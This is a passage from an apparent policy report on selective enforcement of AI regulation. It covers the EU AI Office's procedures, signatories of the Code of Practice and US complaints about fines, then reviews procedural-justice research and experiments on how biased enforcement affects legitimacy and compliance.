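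A provider that receives preliminary findings has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The page limit makes it harder for a large company to overwhelm officials with long submissions. The rules on access to the Commission's file will suit large companies better, because only named outside lawyers and experts may read the full file, while the company's own staff see documents with the secrets removed. A provider with €10 billion in turnover can easily afford these advisers, but one with 40 staff may have to defend itself without them.

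The Commission has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine. Each request for information or other investigative step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes a similar draft for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. The Commission published the draft on 12 October and took comments until 9 November. Long limits suit an understaffed office, but they also let it leave a difficult case against a powerful company open for a decade.

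For AI systems, the July package added two checks on the office's discretion. A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the office to act, and the office must agree or give its reasons for refusing within four months. The office must also publish its decisions, which appear to include decisions to close a case without finding a breach (Council of the EU, 2026). Published closures would help anyone looking for comparable cases. The July regulation on model cases, which would govern any proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, does not require the office to publish its decisions.

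### Companies that signed the code and companies that refused

Much of the European Commission's supervision happens outside formal proceedings. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with providers as the Commission's "first tool of choice" and says it uses formal powers when dialogue is not enough. There is no public record of warnings given in these dialogues.

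How a company fares in this system depends partly on whether it signed the voluntary Code of Practice. Twenty-nine providers had signed by February 2026, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter on EU digital law. Meta refused to sign, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Mondaq's *A look back at the controversial publication*. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

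According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the office concentrates on whether signatories follow the code, and it promised to treat those that fell short soon after signing as acting in good faith. It expects a company that refuses to sign to explain its own methods, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point. Such a company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the office knows less about what it does.

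The AI Act gives the code its legal weight, but the Commission has discretion over whether to ask non-signatories extra questions. Its reason for asking them is sound if Meta discloses less, but would not justify questioning Meta more than an equally secretive signatory. The Commission also has an interest in the code's success, and a company that publicly criticised the code could suspect that the extra questions were a punishment.

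So far, signing the code has not protected anyone from scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed all of it, and they are the two companies that may soon face formal investigation. A signature may still help a company with an ordinary paperwork failure, but nobody outside the office would hear about such a case.

### The American complaint

In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". Secretary of State Marco Rubio had made a similar complaint in December 2025, when the Commission fined Musk's network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. He called that fine an attack on the American people. Later that month the United States barred Thierry Breton,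 the former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country.

The Commission answers that its rules apply to every company that does business in the EU, wherever it is based, and that nationality plays no part in its decisions.

Most defendants in the largest cases are American, but so are most of the companies covered. Of the first seven companies the Commission designated under the Digital Markets Act, five were American, one was Chinese, and one, Booking, was Dutch with an American parent. Critics reply that legislators set the thresholds to catch American companies, but that is a complaint about the legislators rather than the enforcer.

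A European or Chinese company that did the same thing and escaped enforcement would be evidence of selective enforcement, but there is little such evidence on record. Ireland fined the Chinese-owned TikTok €530 million in 2025 for sending Europeans' data to China. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, has the same heavy duties under the Digital Services Act as the American platforms, and it lost a court challenge to that status in 2025. For AI, the best test will be Mistral, the French developer, which has also signed the code. If one of its agents broke into another company's systems and the Commission only sent a letter, the American complaint would be much more persuasive.

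American pressure could also produce the opposite bias. In September 2025 the Commission reportedly delayed a fine of nearly €3 billion on Google for several days because its trade commissioner was worried about tariffs, before imposing it. The delay mattered little, but it suggests that trade policy can influence the timing of a case. France and Germany cannot threaten Brussels with tariffs, so an enforcer that gave in to such threats would favor American companies over European ones.

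Before the AI Office's powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use them firmly, arguing that the regime's credibility depends on penalties. Some Americans will see a fine on OpenAI as protectionism, while some Europeans will see a decision not to fine it as surrender. The Commission can reduce both suspicions by publishing its reasons and, once it safely can, naming the other companies it questioned.

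### Twenty-seven national authorities

The European Commission's AI Office supervises models, AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI inside the very large platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and enforcement will depend on whether member states give them adequate resources. Most small firms will therefore deal with a national regulator, as a start-up would if it built a recruitment tool on somebody else's model, while the Commission supervises companies such as OpenAI.

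For the largest companies, this division avoids a repeat of the Irish problem, because they cannot get more lenient supervision by choosing where to put their headquarters. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described the proposal behind the July package as a further centralisation of enforcement. For small firms, enforcement will depend much more on where they are. Germany issued 2,106 fines under the GDPR and Finland issued 20, according to the Commission's 2024 report. Germany has about 15 times as many people, so it issued roughly seven times as many fines per person.

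Two start-ups that break the same rule in the same way could therefore face very different enforcement in Berlin and Helsinki. This difference alone does not make either authority's enforcement selective, since each may treat all the violators it knows about alike. The founder in Berlin would probably still think it unfair, especially if the Finnish company sells to the same customers.

National authorities can narrow the gap by coordinating through the AI Board, which the Act set up, and by following any guidance the Commission publishes on how to apply the rules. But neither the Board nor the Commission can make a government hire inspectors. ACT warns of a shortage of the independent bodies that must assess some high-risk products before sale, which could delay small firms in some countries even if their regulators were identical. The high-risk duties start in December 2027, so the first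 real comparisons between national authorities are at least a year away.

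## Procedural justice and legitimacy

The enforcement record in the United States and Europe bears mainly on the first step of the four-step argument, that officials treat comparable violators differently. The later steps are psychological, and hold only if people who see favouritism come to doubt the regulator's right to give orders and then obey or support it less. Psychologists and criminologists have studied such links since the 1980s, mostly by asking individuals about the police and the courts, but very little of their research concerns unequal treatment.

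### Belief and justification

The German sociologist Max Weber treated legitimacy as a belief, so for him a government is legitimate if the people it governs think they ought to obey it, and a researcher can find out by asking them. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy*, define legitimacy as popular acceptance of officials' right to govern. They expect people who accept that right to be more willing to pay taxes, enlist in the army and follow rules.

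The political theorist David Beetham objected in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) that defining legitimacy as belief reduces it to opinion, so that a dictator with skilful propagandists could acquire it. Beetham asked instead whether a claim to rule is justified. Rulers must gain and use power according to the rules, both rulers and ruled must hold beliefs that justify those rules, and the ruled must express consent through actions such as voting. Because shared beliefs are part of this test, scholars sometimes cite Beetham for the definition based on belief as well.

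Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies a stricter test of justification to AI governance by asking whether an institution gives public reasons that the people it binds could reasonably accept. Rost rates American courts' use of sentencing algorithms "strained" because trade secrecy stopped judges from checking the method. The Food and Drug Administration's regime for AI medical devices is rated "adequate" because any qualified person can review the evidence. These are one analyst's ratings, but they don't depend on opinion polls.

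The four-step argument depends on legitimacy in the belief sense, because companies and voters act on what they think of a regulator. Favouritism that nobody discovers violates Beetham's first condition but does not change those opinions.

The argument about compliance does not explain why selective enforcement is wrong. Even if favouritism had no effect on compliance, a company that officials singled out would still have a grievance. Meyerson, who edited a collection of essays on procedural justice, therefore argues that the psychological research needs moral theory alongside it. An agency that cared only about being seen as legitimate could improve its ratings by writing politer letters while still sparing the companies it favoured.

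### What makes a procedure seem fair

In the 1970s John Thibaut and Laurens Walker found that people in disputes care about how a decision is made, and especially about having a chance to present their case. In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal extended the idea to decisions of all kinds and proposed six rules by which people judge a procedure.

| Leventhal's rule | What it asks of officials | Does selective enforcement break it? |
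|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Use the same procedure for everyone and over time | Yes, across persons |
| Bias suppression | Keep self-interest and prior loyalties out of the decision | If favour or spite guided the choice |
| Accuracy | Rely on good information | Not necessarily, since every case brought may be sound |
| Correctability | Let people challenge mistakes | Often, since few outsiders can challenge a decision to spare someone |
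| Representativeness | Consider the concerns of all affected groups | If officials hear only from some firms |
| Ethicality | Respect basic moral standards | If officials took bribes or punished speech |

Consistency across persons means that nobody gets a special advantage. Selective enforcement breaks this rule by definition, whatever the official's motive. The FTC's reversal in the Rytr case violated a separate requirement, consistency over time.

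A company can be treated very well in its own case and still be a victim of selective enforcement. Officials might take calls from Pellam, the hypothetical tutoring start-up, extend its deadlines, read its submissions and explain their decision carefully. The unfairness would lie in how they treated its rival, and courtesy to Pellam could not repair that.

Sparing the rival is also unfair in a second way. Bowers and Robinson (2012), in *Perceptions of Fairness and Justice*, distinguish between the legitimacy that comes from fair procedures and the "moral credibility" that comes from punishing people as they deserve. The two can conflict, as they would if the FTC dropped its case against Pellam for the sake of consistency.

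### Tyler's Chicago study

The psychologist Tom Tyler wanted to know why people obey laws that they could usually break without being caught. In the spring of 1984, interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents, and a year later they interviewed 804 of them again. Tyler published the results in 1990 as *Why People Obey the Law*, the founding work on procedural justice and legal compliance.

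The interviewers asked people how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. They also asked how likely people thought they were to be caught, and whether they considered the behaviour morally wrong. To measure legitimacy, they asked whether people felt obliged to obey the police and the courts, and how much they supported these institutions.

Tyler found that legitimacy and personal morality influenced compliance more than the fear of being caught did, as he recounts in *Obeying the Law in America*. He then looked at people who had recently dealt with the police or courts, 652 in the first round and 291 in the second. Their views of these authorities depended more on whether they thought the procedure had been fair than on whether they got what they wanted. Later research on calls to the police fits this pattern. According to Tyler and Mentovich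 (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, about 30 per cent of callers said the police had not solved their problem, but callers judged the police mainly by how fairly they had handled the request.

Self-reported compliance is a weak measure. In the first round, all 1,575 people said they had never taken an inexpensive item from a shop without paying. In the second round, Tyler offered finer choices near the "never" end of the scale, and the answers varied more. But people who like to think of themselves as law-abiding may report both more respect for the law and fewer offences, which would make respect and compliance look connected even if respect had no effect on behaviour.

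The Chicago interviews also give less support to Leventhal's consistency rule than one might expect. In a 1988 analysis of them, Tyler found that people judged a procedure mainly by whether officials were honest, behaved ethically and tried to be fair, and much less by whether their own outcome matched other people's. One likely reason is that a driver with a speeding ticket seldom knows what happened to other drivers. If so, consistency might matter far more to Pellam's founder, who can see her rival's advertisement every day. But the study most often cited for the link between fairness and compliance is not strong evidence that unequal treatment undermines compliance.

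### Two roadside trials

The best way to find out whether fair treatment changes attitudes is to vary the treatment at random. Queensland's police regularly stop drivers to test their breath for alcohol. A normal stop takes less than a minute, and the officer says little beyond how to blow into the device. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012), in *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, randomly assigned 60 of these operations to either the normal routine or a script based on procedural justice. Officers using the script explained why they were testing people, invited questions, thanked drivers for something they had done safely, such as wearing a seat belt, and gave them a newsletter.

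The script improved every main outcome, but only a little. CrimeSolutions' *Queensland Community Engagement Trial (QCET)*, a summary by the US Justice Department, reports that 18 per cent of drivers who heard the script said the stop had changed their views on drink-driving, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Drivers who heard the script also reported slightly more satisfaction and slightly more compliance with the officer. The difference in compliance was 0.07 standard deviations, so the average driver who heard the script scored higher than about 53 per cent of those who did not. *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*, by Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, used the same trial and found that the scripted stops also improved drivers' general views of the police.

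More than 20,000 drivers took part in the trial, but only about 13 per cent returned the questionnaire. Those who did described their cooperation during the stop, and the trial did not test whether they drove sober the following month.

In *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, MacQueen and Bradford (2015) describe their attempt to repeat the result in Scotland during the Christmas road safety campaign of 2013–14. They put the country's 20 road policing units into matched pairs and assigned one unit in each pair to the new approach. Scottish officers thought a fixed script too rigid, so they worked with the researchers on a list of key messages and a leaflet. Drivers filled in questionnaires before and after the change, so the researchers could compare the trends in the two groups of units.

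Drivers' ratings improved over the campaign in the units that carried on as usual, but not in the units that used the new messages. Compared with drivers in the usual-practice units, those in the new-message units thought their stops were less fair and were less satisfied, but these differences were significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than researchers normally accept. The new approach had no significant effect on general trust in the police or on police legitimacy, although all seven of the trial's estimates were negative. The police issued 12,431 questionnaires and got back 816.

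MacQueen and Bradford could not tell why the approach failed. They suggest that the extra messages may have made stops longer, or made officers sound as if they were reading from a card. Scottish officers were also already explaining themselves and reassuring worried drivers before the trial began, and at least 80 per cent of answers to each question about the stops were positive. In Queensland, officers had said very little to drivers before the script was introduced. The Scottish result is therefore better evidence against adding a checklist to conversations that were already going well than against treating drivers fairly.

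Both trials varied how officers spoke to drivers, but not whether officers let some drivers go and charged others for the same offence. An agency could follow the Queensland script exactly with every company it investigated and still choose those companies by their political donations.

### Does fairness cause compliance?

A 2019 meta-analysis pooled surveys from 64 studies with 95 separate samples. People who thought authorities acted fairly tended to consider them legitimate, and people who considered them legitimate tended to report or show more compliance. Both links held in studies that followed people over time, but a direct link from fairness to compliance did not, which suggests that perceived fairness increases compliance mainly by raising legitimacy. However, results varied widely between studies, and there was modest evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print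 positive findings.

The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argue that correlations like these do not show that fairer policing would produce more compliance. They made the case in 2017 and updated it in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020). Their main point is that people's opinions of the police come from a lifetime of family, neighbourhood, cultural and historical influences. A man who grew up distrusting officials may think an ordinary traffic stop unfair, deny that the police have any right to stop him, and break more laws. These three things would be correlated even though none caused another. Causation could also run the other way, if people who have broken the law and been punished decide afterwards that the police treated them badly.

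Following people over time reduces the problem of reverse causation, because a researcher can check whether the opinions or the behaviour came first. It does not remove confounding, because long-standing distrust can shape both this year's opinions and next year's behaviour.

Tyler treated Nagin and Telep's criticism partly as a demand for randomised trials of crime reduction. He replied that experiments and other causal studies already exist in several fields, and that together they justify reform without waiting for a definitive trial in policing. The summer 2017 issue of *New Developments in Procedural Fairness*, a quarterly research digest, summarises the exchange. In a longer defence, Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015) argued that decades of reliance on sanctions had failed to win public trust in the police, the courts and the law. Nagin and Telep answered that their objection was about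 substance, because one polite encounter has little effect compared with a lifetime of other influences. They still favour fair treatment because they consider it valuable in itself.

The critics have the stronger argument about behaviour. Fair treatment can change what people think of an encounter, as it did in Queensland, but there is less evidence that it changes legitimacy and, through it, behaviour. *Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* (Mazerolle and others, 2013) reviewed police programmes designed to apply these ideas and found improvements in satisfaction, cooperation and compliance but no reliable improvement in legitimacy. Something other than legitimacy may therefore have raised compliance. Thacher's *The Limits of Procedural Justice* adds that research has not shown that fair procedures matter more than fair outcomes when police want the public's cooperation.

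In a paper included in the summer 2017 digest, György Gajduschek used Hungarian surveys to argue that punishment plays a crucial part in whether Hungarians obey the law, and that Tyler's theory may describe mainly the English-speaking world.

Nagin and Telep are most sceptical about predatory crimes, such as robbery, because nearly everyone already accepts the laws against them. Few people refrain from robbery because they respect the police. A duty to report a safety incident within 72 hours has no comparable moral tradition behind it. Tyler and Mentovich argue that when a law restricts behaviour few people consider wrong in itself, compliance depends a great deal on whether people think they should obey the law simply because it is the law. They also observe that threats work poorly when officials cannot see the behaviour. In AI regulation, officials can seldom see how a laboratory tests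 its models. Legitimacy might therefore matter more for AI safety rules than for the crimes most of these researchers had in mind. That is an inference, and studies of business compliance are a better guide to whether it holds than surveys of drivers.

### People who only read about enforcement

This research applies differently to the two halves of the fourth step. Some managers and lawyers at a regulated company deal with the regulator in person, so they can tell whether officials listened, explained themselves and kept an open mind, much as a driver stopped by police can. Public support comes from people who have never met anyone at the FTC or the European Commission's AI Office and who know about their cases only from the news.

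Such readers have almost none of the information that mattered most in Chicago. They do not know, for example, whether an official was polite to OpenAI's lawyers. Unlike the Chicago drivers, however, they often know that one company was penalized and another was not, because a news report can compare the two cases. Consistency could therefore matter more to onlookers than to participants. The encounter studies cannot show whether it does, but experiments on unequal punishment test this directly.

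People who only read about unfair treatment may also care less about it than those who experience it. Tyler argues that fair treatment matters because it shows people they are respected members of a group. Tyler and Mentovich describe an experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, in which an experimenter treated students rudely while wearing either a Berkeley or a Stanford sweater. The students' self-esteem fell only when the experimenter appeared to belong to their own university. A voter who reads that the FTC ignored Anthropic's arguments learns nothing about her own standing, though Pellam's founder might well read the same story and think the FTC will treat her that way next.

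Onlookers can also have strong views about the result. Gianni Ribeiro and Emma Antrobus asked 80 people to judge a criminal sentence, varying its severity and whether the jury had a say in it. The researchers predicted that giving the jury a voice would raise confidence in the courts. It did not, but the harsher sentence made people consider the courts more legitimate. The study was small, but it suggests that some members of the public would approve of a heavy fine on an unpopular AI company without asking whether its rivals had done the same.

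Other findings are more encouraging for the argument. Tammi Walker showed students fair or unfair university procedures for handling sexual assault complaints. Those who saw fair procedures had more confidence in the system and were more willing to cooperate with it, even when the outcome went against their wishes. Both experiments appear in the winter 2017 issue of *New Developments in Procedural Fairness*. Like newspaper readers, Walker's students were judging a process on paper, but they could imagine themselves as complainants or defendants, and most newspaper readers will never be defendants in an AI safety case.

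A survey of Australians during the COVID-19 pandemic found that a sense of duty to support the authorities explained compliance with restrictions better than either self-interest or concern about health. Most respondents would have learned of the rules from the news, not from an official. So legitimacy can matter even without direct contact with officials, at least for people who must obey the rule themselves.

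People can also judge an institution more harshly than their own dealings with it. The same winter issue summarises Kathryn Hendley's work on a 2010 survey of Russians, in which people who had been to court praised the judges in their own cases but had more negative views of the courts in general than people who had never been. A study of companies that had dealt with the AI Office might find the same split, but it would not show what the public thinks.

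In Scotland, even a police stop that drivers rated as less fair did not measurably change their general opinion of the police. One story about a company people have never dealt with seems unlikely to have a larger effect on their general trust in government. Opinions of a new AI regulator might be easier to change, since few people have long-held views of it. But people without a settled view of the agency may judge it by their view of the president or of big technology companies.

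Police Chief Magazine's *Police Legitimacy, Procedural Justice, and the Exercise of Police Authority* describes a study whose researchers doubt that officers can create legitimacy simply by acting fairly in everyday encounters. They found that people's judgments of fairness depended substantially on whether officers used their authority, not just on how they used it. Selective enforcement is a complaint about whether officials act, so this finding may apply to it better than the roadside scripts do.

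### The AI company and its regulator

Debates about AI also use "legitimacy" in a second sense that is easy to confuse with this one. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) mainly concerns the power of AI systems and the companies that run them. These systems rank what people read and filter job applicants. Abiri argues that people will question their right to do so however accurate they become, so even a safe and useful system could face a crisis of legitimacy.

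Abiri therefore wants regulators to pursue legitimacy as a goal separate from safety. Abiri argues that institutions people already accept as lawmakers should write the important rules and explain them in terms the public can follow, and that people should be able to get an impartial review of decisions. Abiri also values legal formalities, including published rules that officials apply consistently, and cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang of public opinion in China. Respondents saw government action as more legitimate when it followed legal forms, even when the policy was online censorship and there were no independent courts. Signs of respect, neutrality and voice had a larger effect. The respondents were closer to the position of an onlooker than drivers in a traffic stop are, but the study tested several features of legality together, so it can't show how much of the effect came from consistency.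 It also shows that perceived legitimacy can rise for policies that restrict people's freedom.

A person can distrust an AI company but support its regulator, or the reverse. Someone may deny that OpenAI has any right to decide what ChatGPT tells teenagers, and therefore want the FTC to be tougher. Someone else may trust Anthropic and regard the FTC as a political weapon. Selective enforcement is a direct reason to distrust the regulator, though the person who objects to OpenAI might forgive it if the FTC had at least pursued that company.

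The two kinds of legitimacy are connected, though. Abiri argues that a company's power becomes more acceptable when a recognised public body sets the terms for its use. That benefit would shrink if people thought the body enforced those terms only against companies that were out of favour. Abiri warns that legal forms lose their effect once people see them as being for show, citing research on organisations that won deference by displaying policies that changed little in practice. This part of the argument is theoretical, and Abiri offers no data on how AI users react to uneven enforcement.

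Surveys can blur the distinction. A respondent who reports no confidence in "AI regulation" may distrust the companies, the technology or the agency, but only distrust of the agency would support the third step of the argument.

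## How the public responds to double standards

Most people will never deal with an AI regulator, but news that officials punished one company and spared another might lead them to take rules less seriously in their own lives, or to change their minds about which laws they want. Evidence on rule-breaking comes from experiments and tax records, few of which involve officials who favour one group. Evidence on which laws people want comes mostly from polls, and pollsters have asked about trust in AI regulators but not about favouritism.

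### Why people break rules that others escape

Suppose the traffic wardens in a small town never ticket the councillors' cars. Other drivers notice, and some start to park illegally. One is angry and no longer feels she owes the wardens any respect. Another sees cars on the yellow lines every morning and assumes everybody parks there. A third sees very few tickets on windscreens and decides the risk is worth taking.

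Drivers may park illegally because they resent favouritism, because they copy others, or because they have learned that the risk of a ticket is low. Only resentment fits the four-step argument, in which favouritism causes harm by lowering legitimacy. Drivers who copy others would have done the same if the wardens had been fair but lazy, and those who have learned that the risk is low are responding to weak deterrence. The three explanations also differ on who will misbehave and what would stop them.

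| Explanation | Who breaks the rule more | Does it spread to unrelated rules? | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resentment | Mainly people whom officials do punish, and those who sympathise with them | Yes, if people lose respect for law in general | Fairer choice of cases |
| Copying | Anyone who sees others breaking the rule | Perhaps, if people come to see rule-breaking as normal | Fewer visible violations |
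| Learning the risk | People who expect to escape punishment | Only where the odds look similar | More frequent punishment |

### Audits that target one group

In *Behavioural Responses to Unfair Institutions*, Columbus, Feld and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment that comes close to selective enforcement. They recruited 1,038 people in the UK to play an online game in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, every player received ten points and chose how many to put into a common pot. The researchers tripled the pot and shared it equally, so a player who put in one point got half a point back while the group got three in total. A rule required everyone to put in at least five points.

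In most groups, a computer randomly labelled three players "red" and three "blue". In some of these groups nobody checked the contributions. In others, each player had a 20 per cent chance of a computer audit in each round, and an audited player who had given too little paid a fine of twice the shortfall. In the biased groups, the chance of an audit was 30 per cent for red players and 10 per cent for blue players. Everyone knew the odds and could see how much each player had contributed, who had been audited and who had been fined.

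A player who put in nothing instead of five points gained 2.5 points before any fine. The expected fine was 3 points for a red player and 1 point for a blue one, so on average blue players gained by breaking the rule and red players lost.

Players followed the rule in 88 per cent of decisions under even audits, 84 per cent under biased audits and 80 per cent with no audits. Bias therefore seems to have cancelled about half the benefit of auditing. But the difference between even and biased audits was not quite statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.052), and the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a drop of about eight percentage points.

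The results within the biased groups give little support to the idea that resentment makes people break rules. Red players, who had the grievance, followed the rule in 86 per cent of decisions, compared with 82 per cent for blue players. Deterrence predicts a difference in this direction, but the gap was small enough to be chance, even though the odds made cheating unprofitable for red players and profitable for blue players.

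Bias also had no detectable effect on how much players gave on average, how much they thought people ought to give, or how much they trusted one another in a later game. *Institutional rules and biased rule enforcement* (Columbus, Feld and colleagues, 2025), with 1,254 participants, found no evidence that bias reduced compliance either. Stating a rule affected behaviour more than enforcing it did. The two papers describe very similar experiments and may share many participants, so the later one may not be independent confirmation.

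*Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, 2010), an earlier experiment, also found little effect from inequality. Players could punish one another, and some players' punishments were more effective than others'. Once the researchers controlled for the average strength of punishment, groups with unequal powers cooperated as well as groups with equal powers. But the experiment varied who could punish effectively, not who escaped punishment.

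These null results count against the idea that people automatically stop obeying rules when enforcement is uneven, but they do not rule out a reaction to favouritism in real life. Players had nobody to blame for a random colour, whereas an AI company that escapes a fine may have lobbyists and friends in government. The players also had at most £2 at stake and could not vote to change the auditor.

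### When one injustice affects other laws

In *Flouting the Law* (2005), the legal scholar Nadler tested whether learning of one unjust law makes people more willing to break others. In the first experiment, 98 American students read six newspaper stories, three of them about laws on seizing property, income tax, and landlords' power to search tenants' homes. Half the students read versions that made the laws look reasonable, and the others read versions that made them look unjust. Then, in what seemed to be a separate study, a different experimenter asked how likely the students were to commit eight minor offences.

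Students who had read about unjust laws said they were more likely to break the law. The effect was 0.41 standard deviations, so the average student in that group scored higher than about two-thirds of the other group. When the offences were compared individually, only the answers on copying software differed at the usual 5 per cent level. The answers on paying taxes did not differ at all, perhaps because few of the students had ever filed a return. Nadler also measured only what people said they might do, minutes after reading the stories.

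Two further experiments concerned a man who escapes punishment, which is closer to the complaint about favoured companies. Participants learned about David Cash, an 18-year-old who walked away while his friend attacked a seven-year-old girl. The friend then murdered her. Some participants read an invented report that Cash had gone to prison for a year, and others read that he had received no punishment. They all then acted as jurors in the case of a homeless man who had stolen a shopping cart. The evidence was undisputed and the judge told them to apply the law, but a conviction meant life in prison because the defendant had two earlier felonies. Nadler counted a not-guilty verdict as a refusal to follow the law.

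The ending of the Cash story made no overall difference to the verdicts of the 228 students. Forty-three per cent of those who read that Cash went free acquitted the homeless man, compared with 41 per cent of those who read that Cash went to prison. Women acquitted more often when Cash went free (46 per cent against 32), but men acquitted less often (38 per cent against 57). Nadler had not predicted this difference between women and men and could not fully explain it.

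Nadler then repeated the test online with 149 adults whose average age was 37. This time 39 per cent voted to acquit after reading that Cash went free and 16 per cent after reading that he was jailed, with no real difference between men and women. Among people who read nothing about Cash, the rate was 24 per cent. Neither of the other groups differed from this one by a statistically significant amount, so the gap between them could mean that the unjust outcome made people more willing to defy the law, that the just outcome made them more willing to follow it, or both.

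A juror who acquits may be trying to make the legal system more consistent, rather than deciding that rules no longer bind her. She might reasonably think that if Cash can go free, a homeless man should not spend his life in prison over a shopping cart.

Nadler also discusses a 1988 telephone survey about taxes. People who had heard of a friend, neighbour or co-worker paying more than they supposedly owed after contact with the US tax authority considered tax laws less fair and were more willing to cheat in future. This fits the four-step argument's prediction about onlookers, but people who already meant to cheat may have been more inclined to believe such stories.

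### How rule-breaking spreads

The strongest evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Britain's poll tax, which lasted three years. In 1990 Margaret Thatcher's government replaced the local property tax in England and Wales with a flat charge on nearly every adult, regardless of income or home value. Many people thought it unfair and refused to pay. Besley, Jensen and Persson (2023), in *Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion*, followed 346 local councils from 1980 to 2009 and found that average evasion rose from just under 3 per cent to between 10 and 15 per cent under the poll tax.

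The government abolished the poll tax in 1993 and brought back a charge linked to property values, which removed the original grievance. Evasion still averaged 6.3 per cent in 1993–94, so resentment of the poll tax was probably not the only cause. Councils with high evasion under the poll tax continued to have more of it than other councils for about ten years, although the two groups had been almost identical before 1990.

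Besley and colleagues explain the delay with a model of reputation. When nearly everyone pays, an evader who gets caught stands out as unusually dishonest. When many people evade, getting caught reveals less about a person's character, so the shame is weaker and more people are willing to take the chance. People learn how common evasion is only after a delay, so each year's evasion depends partly on the year before. In simplified form:

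evasion after *t* years = normal level + initial jump × α*ᵗ*

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly people respond to what their neighbours did last year. If α were 0.8, an initial ten-percentage-point jump in evasion would shrink to eight points after one year and to about one after ten years. If people ignored their neighbours, α would be zero and evasion would return to normal at once.

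Weaker enforcement, which could have taught people that the risk of punishment was low, probably does not explain the gap between councils with high and low poll-tax evasion. Both groups sent out similar numbers of court summonses for each payment reminder. Businesses, which paid a separate local tax, did not evade more in the high-evasion councils, which suggests that those councils were no worse at collecting money. The total loss was between £3.9 billion and £5.5 billion in 2009 prices, and about half of it came after the government had abolished the tax.

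People who refused to pay the poll tax thought it unfair because of what the law demanded, not because officials spared some evaders, so the case supports only part of the argument about selective enforcement. A sense of unfairness can start a wave of non-compliance, and people copying one another can keep it going after the cause has gone. If the same applied to favouritism, compliance might take years to recover after officials began to treat everyone alike.

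Other studies also suggest that people copy those around them. In Columbus and colleagues' game, each additional group member who followed the rule in the first round raised a player's chance of following it in the last round by about four percentage points. Players were grouped at random, so the effect did not come from rule-followers choosing to play together.

In *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies* (2016), Gächter and Schulz looked for a similar effect between countries. They asked 2,568 students in 23 countries to roll a die in private and report the result, paying more for higher numbers but nothing for a six. Honest students would have claimed 2.5 units of money on average, and students who always lied for the maximum would have claimed 5. Gächter and Schulz compared the claims with an index of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud in each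 country, based on data from at least eight years earlier.

Students claimed 3.17 units on average in countries where rule-breaking was less common and 3.53 where it was more common, a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations. The share of students who lied to claim the maximum was unrelated to the index of rule-breaking. The difference arose because more students in the second group bent the rules, for example by rolling twice and reporting the better result. Gächter and Schulz conclude that people judge how much dishonesty they can justify by the amount they see around them. But countries differ in many other ways, and the index measures how common violations are, not whether officials favour some people over others.

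Experience of enforcement can also teach people that the risk of being caught is low. *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, a laboratory experiment by Kasper and Alm, found that audits that uncovered much of a person's undeclared income made that person more honest afterwards, while audits that missed much of it made them less honest. In Columbus and colleagues' game, rule-breakers became about 23 percentage points less likely to comply in the round after an audit, but their motives are harder to separate. They may have resented the audit, or assumed that another was unlikely to follow so soon.

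Publicity can also increase violations. Nadler cites the argument that a well-publicised crackdown on tax cheats may suggest that everyone cheats. Similarly, an official who announces that companies failed to disclose dozens of AI incidents, hoping to deter others, may give the impression that concealment is normal in the industry.

### Who holds the power to punish

Some experiments vary the official instead of the odds of punishment. *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans* (Baldassarri and Grossman, 2011) reports an experiment with 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives. The farmers played a contribution game like the British one, except that a single monitor could punish players who gave too little. In some groups the farmers elected the monitor, and in others the researchers chose one by lottery.

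The farmers responded more to monitors they had elected. Elected and randomly chosen monitors had the same powers, so if they used them equally often, fear of punishment cannot explain the difference. A companion article on the same project, Grossman and Baldassarri's *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, also found that central monitors increased cooperation, and that the size of the increase depended on how the monitors had gained their power.

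This experiment is among the best evidence that legitimacy itself changes behaviour. However, it concerns how officials get their jobs, and the researchers did not vary whether monitors punished people evenly. An elected monitor who spared relatives might soon have lost the advantage of being elected, or the farmers might have forgiven the favouritism. Most American states elect their attorneys general, while the president appoints the FTC's commissioners, so the result might suggest that people would accept a state's lawsuit against OpenAI more readily than a federal one. But the farmers chose someone from their own cooperative, whereas a state attorney general belongs to a party that many residents voted against.

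An official's motive can matter too. *Punishment*, a research review, describes an experiment in Liberia in which leaders could punish people who did not cooperate. Punishment improved cooperation when the leaders received a flat fee, but not when they profited from the punishments. The review argues that punishment is more likely to work when people think the authority is impartial. The Liberian experiment fits the worry about captured or vengeful regulators better than the colour experiment does, because participants could see why a leader might want to punish them.

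### Trust in AI regulators and demand for rules

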